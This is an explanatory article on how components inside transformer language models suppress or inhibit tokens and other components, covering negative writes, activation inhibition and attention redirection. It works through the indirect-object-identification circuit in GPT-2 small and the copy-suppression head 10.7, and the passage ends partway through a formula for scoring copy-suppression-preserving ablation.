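# Suppression and inhibition inside language models

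## What does it mean for one part of a language model to suppress another?

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained model arrives at those probabilities by breaking the calculation into understandable pieces. Many of the pieces they have described strengthen something. For example, one copies a name from earlier in the text, and another raises the scores of plural nouns. Other pieces lower the score of a word that earlier layers favoured, cancel a signal, or keep another piece from becoming active. Researchers use "suppression" and "inhibition" for all of these. This loose usage causes trouble because the mechanisms leave different traces, and because a minus sign inside a model sometimes reflects only how the calculation is written.

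### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, and most work on their internals relies on the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and no layer replaces the vector it receives. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total at a token position is the *residual stream*:

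$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_c o_c$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's starting vector and $o_c$ is the vector that component $c$ added to the stream, or "wrote". Components can only add to the stream, so what one writes stays there unless a later component writes its negative.

An attention layer moves information between token positions using several *attention heads* that run in parallel. Each head has two sets of weights. The *QK circuit* (query-key) determines where the head attends. It computes a score $s_{qk} = x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$ for the current position $q$ and each position $k$ up to and including $q$, and the softmax function turns these scores into attention weights $A_{qk}$ that sum to one. The *OV circuit* (output-value) determines what the head writes once it attends, so the head's output at $q$ is $\sum_k A_{qk} W_{OV}\, x_k$. Two heads can therefore attend to the same name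 while one raises that name's output score and the other lowers it.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through an activation function $f$ to get its activation, $a = f(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$. It then writes a fixed direction scaled by that activation, $a\,w_{\text{out}}$, to the stream. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Many language models use smoother versions that behave much like ReLU except near zero.

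After the last layer the model rescales the stream and takes its dot product with one direction per token, the rows of the *unembedding* matrix $W_U$. Each dot product is a *logit*, the raw score of that token. Softmax then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

### How researchers measure a component's effect

The final vector is a sum, so each logit is also a sum if the rescaling is held fixed. *Direct logit attribution* measures a single component's contribution to a token's logit by multiplying the component's output by the token's row of the unembedding matrix, $W_U[t] \cdot o_c$. If "John" has a logit of 3 because one head contributed 5 and another contributed −2, the method shows both numbers. It leaves out a component's effects through later components.

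*Ablation* detects those indirect effects. The researcher replaces a component's output with something uninformative, runs the rest of the model as usual, and looks at what changes. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They got noisy results when they replaced a head's output with zero. They noted that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant. So they instead used the head's average output over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was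 carrying a name. Even a well-chosen replacement can give misleading results when later components compensate for the missing one within the same run, which is known as *self-repair*.

Heads and neurons are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but a single one often does several jobs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is *superposition*: the model represents more *features*, directions in activation space that stand for something recognisable, than it has neurons, and the directions overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) tries to recover them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

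$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(\dots)_i$$

On any input, most of the activations $f_i$ are zero, and the ReLU keeps the rest positive. A *transcoder* is a similar dictionary that predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. Researchers link such features into *attribution graphs*, which show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the model's output on a single prompt.

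### Three operations under one name

In a *negative write*, a component adds a vector that points against a token's unembedding direction, so that $W_U[t] \cdot o_c < 0$ and the token's logit falls, or against some other direction already in the residual stream. For example, if the stream contains $4d$ and a head writes $-3d$, later layers receive only $d$. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *negative head* for an attention head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular completions. A component may also cancel a direction just to free space in a crowded stream. Elhage and colleagues suggested this explanation for neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, so that each neuron subtracts what it detects.

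*Activation inhibition* happens one step earlier, at the input of a neuron or feature. Suppose one signal contributes +3 to the sum that feeds a ReLU neuron and another contributes −4. Without the inhibiting signal, the activation is ReLU(3) = 3. With it, the activation is ReLU(3 − 4) = 0, and the neuron writes nothing. An inhibiting signal of −40 would also produce zero, so once the sum is below zero, stronger inhibition doesn't change the neuron's output or its downstream effects.

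*Attention redirection* works through the queries or keys of a later head. Suppose a head that copies names has attention scores of 2 for both "Mary" and "John", so it attends half to each. If its OV circuit adds 4 to the logit of a name that gets its full attention, each name gains 2. An earlier head can change this by writing a vector $u$ at the query position, with $u^\top W_{QK}\, x_{\text{John}} = -3$ and no effect on the score for "Mary". The scores become 2 and −1, the attention weights become 0.95 and 0.05, and the two names gain about 3.8 and 0.2. The logit for "John" is now about 1.8 lower, although no component wrote a negative contribution to it.

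The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small contains both negative writes and attention redirection. Its S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name-copying heads so that those heads attend less to the repeated name. Its negative name mover heads attend to names and write outputs that lower those names' logits. Direct logit attribution detects the negative name movers, but it attributes the S-inhibition heads' whole effect to the later name-copying heads. This is one practical reason to distinguish the two operations.

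Redirection is harder to see than a negative write, but it can also be broken into parts. An attention score is a product of two vectors, and if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum of positive and negative terms, one for every pair of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, computed these terms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it was asked to answer yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads, called concordance heads, had a positive term for the pair banana and yellow and a negative term for banana and red. In another group, called discordance heads, the signs were reversed. The team then weakened a "yellow" feature and injected a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the model's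 answer changed from yes to no, so the terms causally affect the answer. They don't fully account for a head's attention, because attention to one position also depends on the scores of the others, and Kamath and colleagues had no automatic way to pick out the inhibitory terms that matter.

### Suppression at the output is relative

Softmax creates that competition, including in the model's final answer. Suppose three tokens A, B and C have logits of 3, 2 and 0. One component could subtract 2 from A's logit. A different component could instead leave A's logit unchanged and add 2 to the logits of both B and C.

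| | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 0 | 0.71, 0.26, 0.04 |
| After subtracting 2 from A | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |
| After adding 2 to B and C | 3, 4, 2 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 |

The two interventions have the same result, because adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore scored their model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which a uniform shift doesn't change. Another option is to subtract the mean from a component's contributions before reading them, which turns both (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) into (−4/3, 2/3, 2/3).

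"Suppresses A" and "promotes everything else" can describe the same effect, but one description is often simpler. The difference is small in a vocabulary of three tokens. GPT-2 small has about 50,000, so when a component lowers one token relative to all the others, it is much simpler to say that it suppresses that token. "Suppresses" is the better word when a component lowers a few tokens relative to the rest and treats the rest alike, and "promotes" is better when it raises a few.

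*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examined whether a model handles a negated statement by building up the negated answer or by pushing down the positive one. The final probabilities don't show which happened, so the study looked at which tokens the middle attention layers raised and lowered most. When the positive answer was "Europe", the most lowered tokens included "Europeans" and "european". A language model used as an annotator found related tokens like these among the most lowered in more than 30% of examples. More often, it found evidence of building up the negated answer. The paper concludes that the model does both, and that building up the negated answer plays the larger part.

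### When a minus sign means something

The ambiguity goes further inside the model, because the sign of a single activation is partly a convention. $a\,d$ and $(-a)(-d)$ add the same vector to the stream. If a direction runs from female names to male names, an activation of −1 along it equals an activation of +1 along the reversed direction, so whether the component "suppresses male names" or "promotes female names" depends on which direction was chosen. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports a similar case, in which one part of a name-copying head in GPT-2 small lowers a feature for an upcoming male name and raises another for an upcoming female name.

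The choice of sign is also a convention for the residual stream as a whole. Elhage and colleagues observe that one can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour. The same is true of reversing every direction at once. In a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU, activations are never negative, so any minus sign has to go into the direction $d_i$. Other dictionaries, known as signed codes, allow negative activations.

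The choice of which sign to call excitation and which to call inhibition stops being arbitrary at the non-linear steps. ReLU(−3) is not −ReLU(3), so a neuron's threshold distinguishes excitation from inhibition whatever the labels. Softmax does the same for logits, where higher always means more probable, and for attention scores. Activation inhibition, negative writes to the logits and attention redirection take effect at these steps. A claim of suppression therefore has to relate a component to a particular target and to one of these steps, or show that the component responds to the target and cancels it.

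One way to test for cancelling is to hide the target from the suppressor and see whether the suppression stops. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* ran this test on a small four-layer model, where six heads in one layer together removed about 90% of the output of a single head two layers earlier (the median over 300 prompts). To check whether the six heads were responding to that output or writing a fixed vector that happened to oppose it, the experimenters subtracted it from what the heads took in through their OV circuits and left it in place for the rest of the model. Most of the cancelling disappeared, which showed that the heads were responding to what they removed. Copy suppression, in which a head lowers the score of a token that earlier layers predict and that already appears in the text, is conditional in the same way. McDougall and colleagues argue that the head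 has nothing to suppress once the earlier prediction is gone.

Ablating the suppressor also provides evidence of suppression, because its target should recover. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) replaced the output of each head in turn with its average, in three models of 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, it selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the correct name over a repeated one. It then checked where the selected heads attend. From the last position, their mean attention to the second occurrence of the repeated name was 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527, in order of model size. The paper rightly treats these figures as a description of the heads and not as confirmation of suppression, because a head can attend strongly to a name without affecting it much. In the 410-million-parameter model, the head with the largest effect gave the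 name only a third of its attention.

For attention, the weights can provide evidence of suppression that doesn't depend on how directions are labelled. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose behaviour they call same-set suppression. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17 (1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite). After the head's query and key weights are applied, the similarity is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for a country and cities elsewhere. Reversing every direction in the residual stream would not change any of these numbers.

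The near-zero figure deserves less weight than it seems to, because the team had subtracted the average over countries. After that subtraction, a large negative entry for one country forces small positive entries for the rest. But the subtraction can't create the single deep dip at a country's own cities, where there might instead have been a peak at some foreign ones. This is the economy argument again, applied to attention. Luger and colleagues also say that the pattern is much less clean in ordinary text, and they regard it as only part of what the head does with places.

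### Inhibition in vision models

Work on image-recognition networks had already raised the question of how to study inhibition. In *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) noted that a slight majority of the weights in such networks are negative, yet nearly every tool for interpreting a unit relies on the images that excite it most. There is no reason to expect that the images that instead drive a unit furthest below zero have anything meaningful in common, because ReLU turns every negative value into zero, so the unit's output is the same whether it is slightly or far below zero.

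An experiment with 48 people supported this. Participants saw six images that strongly excited a feature, then picked another exciting image and the most inhibiting image from a set of nine. They identified the exciting image well at every depth of the network. In the first layer, the inhibiting image tends to be the exciting one with its colours reversed, and participants identified it significantly better there than in the middle and late layers.

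Hamblin and colleagues proposed looking instead at *maximally tense images*, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. They calculated how much each activation in the previous layer contributed to the unit's input by multiplying that activation by the gradient of the unit with respect to it, then added up the positive and negative contributions separately. For a tense image, both totals are large, but the unit stays just below its threshold. The negative weights evidently keep the unit from firing by mistake on these images. Some of the tense images for a curve-detecting unit contained a curve in the preferred orientation in one spot and an opposing curve in another.

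A clear example of suppression is a toy network that computes "exclusive or", meaning its output is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. No network can do this without negative weights. When both inputs are on, a hidden unit that detects either input excites the output, but another that detects both together inhibits it, so the output stays at zero.

Superposition makes inhibition harder to interpret. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, a task that needs twelve hidden units for an exact solution. With twelve, each input affected only its own output. With ten, eight or six, inputs also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled. This cancellation looks like functional inhibition, but the network needs it only because it has too few hidden units to keep its features separate. Something similar seemed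 to happen in the deeper layers of a full-sized network, where the same few images, of a dog's face or an emergency vehicle, registered as tense for at least 15 of 20 sampled features. Hamblin and colleagues concluded that a clear account of inhibition in deep layers would probably have to wait for methods that separate superposed features, such as the dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues and others were building for language models.

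## How do attention heads keep the wrong name out of an answer?

The sentence about Mary, John and the drink is an example of *indirect object identification* (IOI). The full prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the model has to name the indirect object, Mary, instead of repeating the subject, John. Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

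Copying a name from earlier in the sentence isn't enough to solve the task, because both names appear there. The model also has to exclude "John". Wang and colleagues traced how it does this to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

### From the repeated name to the answer

They found the heads with *path patching*, working backwards from the output. They ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original prompt with one head's output taken from the other version, and let the change reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or the queries of certain later heads. To isolate that connection, they kept all the other heads at their original outputs while computing the destination's input. If the logit difference dropped, the connection mattered for the answer.

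On the example prompt, the circuit works as follows. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, and both counts start from zero.

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* 0.1 and 3.0 attend back to the first "John" and write its position. *Induction heads* 5.5 and 6.9 supply similar information. An induction head normally continues repeated text by attending to whatever followed the earlier occurrence of the current word, here "went". It finds that word thanks to *previous token heads* 2.2 and 4.11, which record at "went" that "John" came just before. In this circuit, the induction heads' output serves as a pointer to the first "John".
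2. At the final word, "to", *S-inhibition heads* 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John", with an average attention weight of 0.51 (the S stands for subject). They copy the information about the repetition to the final position, where it enters the queries of later heads.
3. Because of those queries, *name mover heads* 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise her logit.
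4. *Negative name mover heads* 10.7 and 11.10 attend to "Mary" too, but lower her logit. "Mary" still wins, by less than she otherwise would.

Wang and colleagues checked that the name movers copy names by passing the vectors of names through each head's OV circuit and reading off the tokens it raised most. The original name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative heads passed the same test 98% of the time when the sign of their output was reversed. The circuit also includes eight *backup name movers*, which mostly start copying names when the regular name movers are missing.

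Wang and colleagues then kept only the 26 heads and replaced all the others with their averages. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. The next table shows what happened when they also removed whole groups from the circuit. The circuit includes three heads with less distinct attention patterns, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which influence the S-inhibition heads' keys.

| Heads removed from the circuit | Remaining logit difference |
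|---|---|
| None | 3.10 |
| Duplicate token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0.60 |
| Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) | 1.31 |
| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 0.97 |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 0.24 |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | 2.11 |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | 4.07 |

The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which ran as usual throughout. Removing any one of them after the first had little effect, but removing all of these later layers together changed the full model's logit difference to −1.1. Their role in the task remains unexplained.

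### Helpful and harmful suppression

The S-inhibition heads suppress "John" by steering the name movers' attention away from it. When Wang and colleagues patched the connection from these four heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John". Without the S-inhibition heads, the circuit gives the two names nearly equal logits. Keeping just one of the four gives a logit difference between 0.43 and 1.01, so no single head produces most of the effect.

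The S-inhibition heads are easy to overlook. Edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, gives them low scores. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that the method loses some of them when it must return a small circuit. Using it only to make a generous shortlist, then pruning that list with a more careful method, kept all four heads.

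The negative name movers lower the logit for "Mary", the right answer, which hurts performance on this task. Removing both heads raises the circuit's logit difference by almost 1. Removing only one hardly changes it (3.13 without head 11.10 and 3.27 without head 10.7), so each seems able to compensate for the loss of the other. Wang and colleagues hadn't expected to find heads that reliably work against the right answer. They speculated that such heads hedge the model's prediction because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

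### Position and name

An S-inhibition head could mark "John" as the name to avoid in two ways. It could transmit which name it is, or where the name first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues altered the prompts, recorded the S-inhibition heads' outputs, and inserted these outputs into runs on the original prompts. Replacing Mary and John with, say, Alice and Bob keeps the positions but makes the name information irrelevant. Starting with "When John and Mary" and leaving the rest alone keeps the repeated name but moves its first occurrence. Making Mary the giver reverses both signals. Combinations of these changes gave six conditions, with the following logit differences:

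| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals reversed, the model prefers "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The results come close to a simple sum:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. The mean error is 7% of the normal logit difference. Position has more than twice the weight of the name.

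The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing only the position information in their outputs produced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name produced less than 8%. The signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the subject, because adding text before the sentence barely changed the logit difference (from 3.56 to 3.57). Wang and colleagues couldn't say exactly how the model represents it.

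### A channel one dimension wide

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for the signal in GPT-2 small's weights. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each head can write to only 64 of them. A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, splits a head's OV matrix into 64 simple terms:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term reads one direction, $v_i$, and writes along one direction, $u_i$, with strength $s_i$. To find which of these directions affect the queries of a name mover, Merullo and colleagues used a measure that, for a single term, reduces to $\|u_i^\top W_{QK}\| / \|W_{QK}\|$, where $W_{QK}$ belongs to name mover 9.9. The measure was too noisy on whole heads to distinguish pairs of heads known to interact from random pairs, but it gave clear outliers on single terms, including one term of head 8.6 that scored five standard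 deviations above the average for that head.

Deleting such a term from the weights weakened the inhibition, which Merullo and colleagues measured as head 9.9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. This difference averaged about 0.7. Deleting the top-scoring term in one S-inhibition head usually reduced it by 7–14%, though head 7.3 had little effect. Keeping only the top-scoring term in each S-inhibition head left a difference of about 0.3. Keeping only each head's strongest term (the one with the largest $s_i$) left 0.04, so the signal to the name mover isn't simply whatever these heads write most strongly.

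They also replaced the output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction of the head's top term, varying the vector's size and sign across 200 prompts. One sign made the name mover avoid the first name and the other made it avoid the second, regardless of which name the sentence repeated. Positive and negative values therefore both inhibit, but they inhibit different positions.

An intervention that changes attention may not change the answer, and interventions on a few directions can be misleading. Merullo and colleagues therefore exchanged the channel's contents between minimally different prompts. This removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and flipped the preferred name in 35% of cases. A single direction that other researchers had optimised for the purpose did somewhat better, removing 111.5% of the difference and flipping the name in 45.1% of cases. The channel clearly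 has a large effect on the model's preference, but the flip rates show that it often doesn't determine the answer alone. Franco (2024) also found, in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, that heads in GPT-2 small often communicate on this task through a few singular vectors.

### Inhibition heads on other tasks

If these heads work only on sentences about Mary and John, studying them teaches us little about the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. Each prompt contains one solved example, then a description of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them. They used GPT-2 medium because GPT-2 small does poorly on this task. GPT-2 medium always answered with one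 of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time.

Path patching showed that the most important heads for the two tasks overlap by 78%, or 25 of 32. This overlap isn't evidence that the model reuses inhibition, because three inhibition heads and one negative head are among the seven that the tasks don't share. The other three are "content gatherer" heads, which the colour task uses to point the copying heads towards the right object. The inhibition heads were active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over both right and wrong colours. Replacing their outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1–3%.

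Merullo and colleagues then forced the three inhibition heads and the negative head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. It was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative head. As expected from the IOI circuit, the copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours. But they had to know the answer to choose where the heads should attend. The experiment therefore shows that the connection from inhibition heads to copying heads also works on a very different prompt, but not that GPT-2 medium makes good use of it there.

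The Laundry List task in *Talking Heads* is better evidence of reuse. The prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Without any intervention, GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects and inhibited them. Merullo and colleagues then set the heads' outputs to various points in the three-dimensional space spanned by the top inhibition terms. Different regions of this space made the name mover attend to different positions in the list. With around nine or ten objects, the regions became small and fragmented, which may help explain why the model does worse on longer lists. Choosing the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight, it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's level with four. These gains again depend on knowing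 the answer, so they measure the channel's capacity rather than how well the model uses it.

### Other models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used path patching on Pythia, a family of open models. They found S-inhibition heads, name movers and negative heads in every model they tested from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The S-inhibition heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect that all earlier heads had on the heads that write the answer.

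The negative heads are less consistent across models. In Pythia they help, because both names already have high scores when these heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that appears more often. GPT-2 medium's negative head, 19.1, also attends to the repeated name and lowers its score, and it has the largest direct effect on the logit difference of any head in that model. Negative heads can therefore also help keep the wrong name out, and the harmful version in GPT-2 small isn't typical of the models studied.

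Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found less consistent results across three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. In each model, Xu picked the five heads that attended most selectively to the subject from the final position and replaced their outputs with averages. The share of prompts on which the right name was the top prediction fell by 33 percentage points in Pythia and 32 in OLMo. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by about 4 and 7 points. In OLMoE this share didn't fall, but the logit difference shrank from 3.95 to 0.95, an effect that a study of only the top prediction would have missed.

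Xu's results show that heads attending to the repeated name matter in all three models, but not how those heads work. A negative head like 19.1 would pass the same selection test as an S-inhibition head, and Xu didn't use path patching to tell them apart. The exact figures also call for some caution. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues report 99.3% on prompts that look very similar. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model.

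Even within one model, the circuit varies with the wording of the prompt. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced circuits for individual IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma-2 2B, and found families of related circuits instead of a single one. Some heads responded to almost the same signals across templates, while others appeared in two circuits of the same model but responded to nearly unrelated signals in each.

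There is little evidence from larger models. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) ranks heads by their effect on IOI in models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The top five heads are spread over several layers in Pythia, but they are all in the first layer in the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups, so a single ablation disables several heads at once. The ranking doesn't identify what any head does, and it can't confirm or rule out S-inhibition in models of that size.

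### How far one template reaches

An experiment on a single template can show what effect a head has on those prompts and which later heads it acts through, but it can't establish the head's main function. For example, induction heads point to a name in this circuit, but they were named for continuing repeated text.

Small departures from the template can also change what the heads do. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names appeared twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned the subject instead. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that the isolated circuit performs better than the full model on prompts that repeat both names. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6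 divides its attention between the second mention of each name. In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to the subject. So a circuit that reproduces the model's answers on the original template can work differently from the model on a close variant.

The S-inhibition heads may also help prevent repetition in ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues found that, on web pages, these heads are most active in lists and other places where repetition would be wrong. For example, they attend from a comma to items already listed. This fits what the heads do in IOI and the Laundry List task, but strong attention alone doesn't show that they changed the next word.

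The negative name movers also lower the logits of tokens that aren't names. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, so that the correct next token in the second half was always one from the first. The heads lowered the logit of that correct token.

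## How does a copy-suppression head work?

McDougall and colleagues found that one rule accounts for the negative name movers' effects on names and on repeated random tokens in GPT-2 small, although the two effects look unrelated. They studied one of the two heads, 10.7 (often written L10H7), on ordinary web text, where it mostly performs copy suppression, lowering the logit of a predicted token that already appears in the context.

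### From "love" to "war"

Suppose the text so far is "All's fair in love and". At the word "and", the following happens:

1. Components in earlier layers predict that "love" comes next, because it has just appeared. Their outputs add the direction for "love" to the residual stream.
2. Head 10.7 computes its query from that stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
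3. The head's OV circuit writes a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love". The logit of "love" falls, and "war" becomes the top prediction.

Without head 10.7, GPT-2 small completes "All's fair in love and" with "love". The head doesn't need to store the proverb, because other components supply "war" and the head only makes "love" less likely. Similarly, after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", it makes a second "Adobe" less likely, which helps make "passwords" the top prediction.

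To find out how typical these examples are, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. They replaced the head's output with its average and measured the change in *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. They then sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head helped most, which account for half of its total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

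- A token from the context was among the model's ten likeliest predictions just before the head acted.
- That token was among the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

About 80% of the sampled cases met all three conditions. The first condition relies on the *logit lens*, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict at that point.

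Most of the head's benefit comes from its direct effect on the logits. Removing only this effect raised the average loss by about 0.010, from roughly 3.03, while removing only the head's effects on later components raised it by 0.0016.

### What the head writes

The sampled cases show what the head does on particular texts. The weights show what it would do with any token in the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues multiplied the head's OV matrix by token vectors on both sides:

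$$M_{OV} = W_U\, W_{OV}\, E$$

Each column of $E$ represents one input token after the model's first MLP layer has processed it, with no information from other tokens. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $M_{OV}$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of token $i$ when it attends only to token $j$. Each diagonal entry is the amount the head adds to a token's logit when it attends only to that same token.

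The diagonal entry is among the ten most negative of about 50,000 entries in its column for 84.70% of the vocabulary, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "their".

Real text gives similar results. In 78.24% of cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. In 42% of cases, the token was in the top ten but not first, and the most suppressed token was usually a close relative, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another form of the same verb. For example, after "Wrap up the salmon fillets", the head attended to "Wrap" and suppressed "wrapping" most. Simple rules for such relatives covered 90% of these cases. Related tokens have similar vectors, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.52, and McDougall and colleagues doubt that this overlap explains the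 whole effect. They suggest that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

### Where the head attends

A similar matrix describes the head's attention:

$$M_{QK} = W_U\, W_{QK}\, E$$

The query is the unembedding vector of a single token, as if the model were predicting only that token. Each row of the matrix contains one such query's attention scores for every token that could appear in the context. If the head attends to whatever token the model is predicting, the largest score in each row should be on the diagonal, where the predicted token and the context token are the same, and this is true of 95.72% of rows.

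A head that simply attends from each word to earlier copies of the same word could also pass this test, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The vector for "love" as an input therefore resembles the vector for "love" as a prediction. To rule this explanation out, McDougall and colleagues built the queries from input embeddings instead. The matching token's median rank fell from 1 to between 64 and 79, depending on the exact version of the vectors. Head 3.0, one of the duplicate token heads in the name circuit, shows the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for input embeddings and about 1,900 for unembedding vectors. A rank of 64 out of 50,000 is still high, so head 10.7 has some tendency to match identical words, but it matches predictions much more precisely.

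An experiment on the name task confirmed that the head's attention depends on the earlier prediction. The team replaced the name movers' contribution to the negative heads' input with their contribution from a sentence with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to both names in the original sentence, with a remaining difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

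### How much of the head this explains

A head could have these weights and still do something else most of the time. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything from head 10.7 except copy suppression and measured how much of the head's effect remained. They call this *copy-suppression-preserving ablation* (CSPA).

The head's output at position $D$ is a sum of vectors $r_{DS}$, one for each earlier position $S$, already weighted by attention. CSPA restricts this sum in two ways. The OV part keeps only the component of each vector that lowers the logit of the token at $S$:

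$$\tilde r_{DS} = \min(0,\; r_{DS}\cdot \hat u_S)\,\hat u_S$$

where $\hat u_S$ is that token's unembedding direction, scaled to length one. The QK part keeps the vectors from only 5% of the earlier positions, those whose tokens the model most strongly predicts at $D$ according to the logit lens. It replaces the other vectors with averages. At "and" in the proverb, what survives is the part of the contribution from "love" that points against "love".

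The score compares the model's predictions before and after the ablation using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CSPA}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}}, \qquad D = \sum_t \pi_t \log\frac{\pi_t}{\pi'_t}$$

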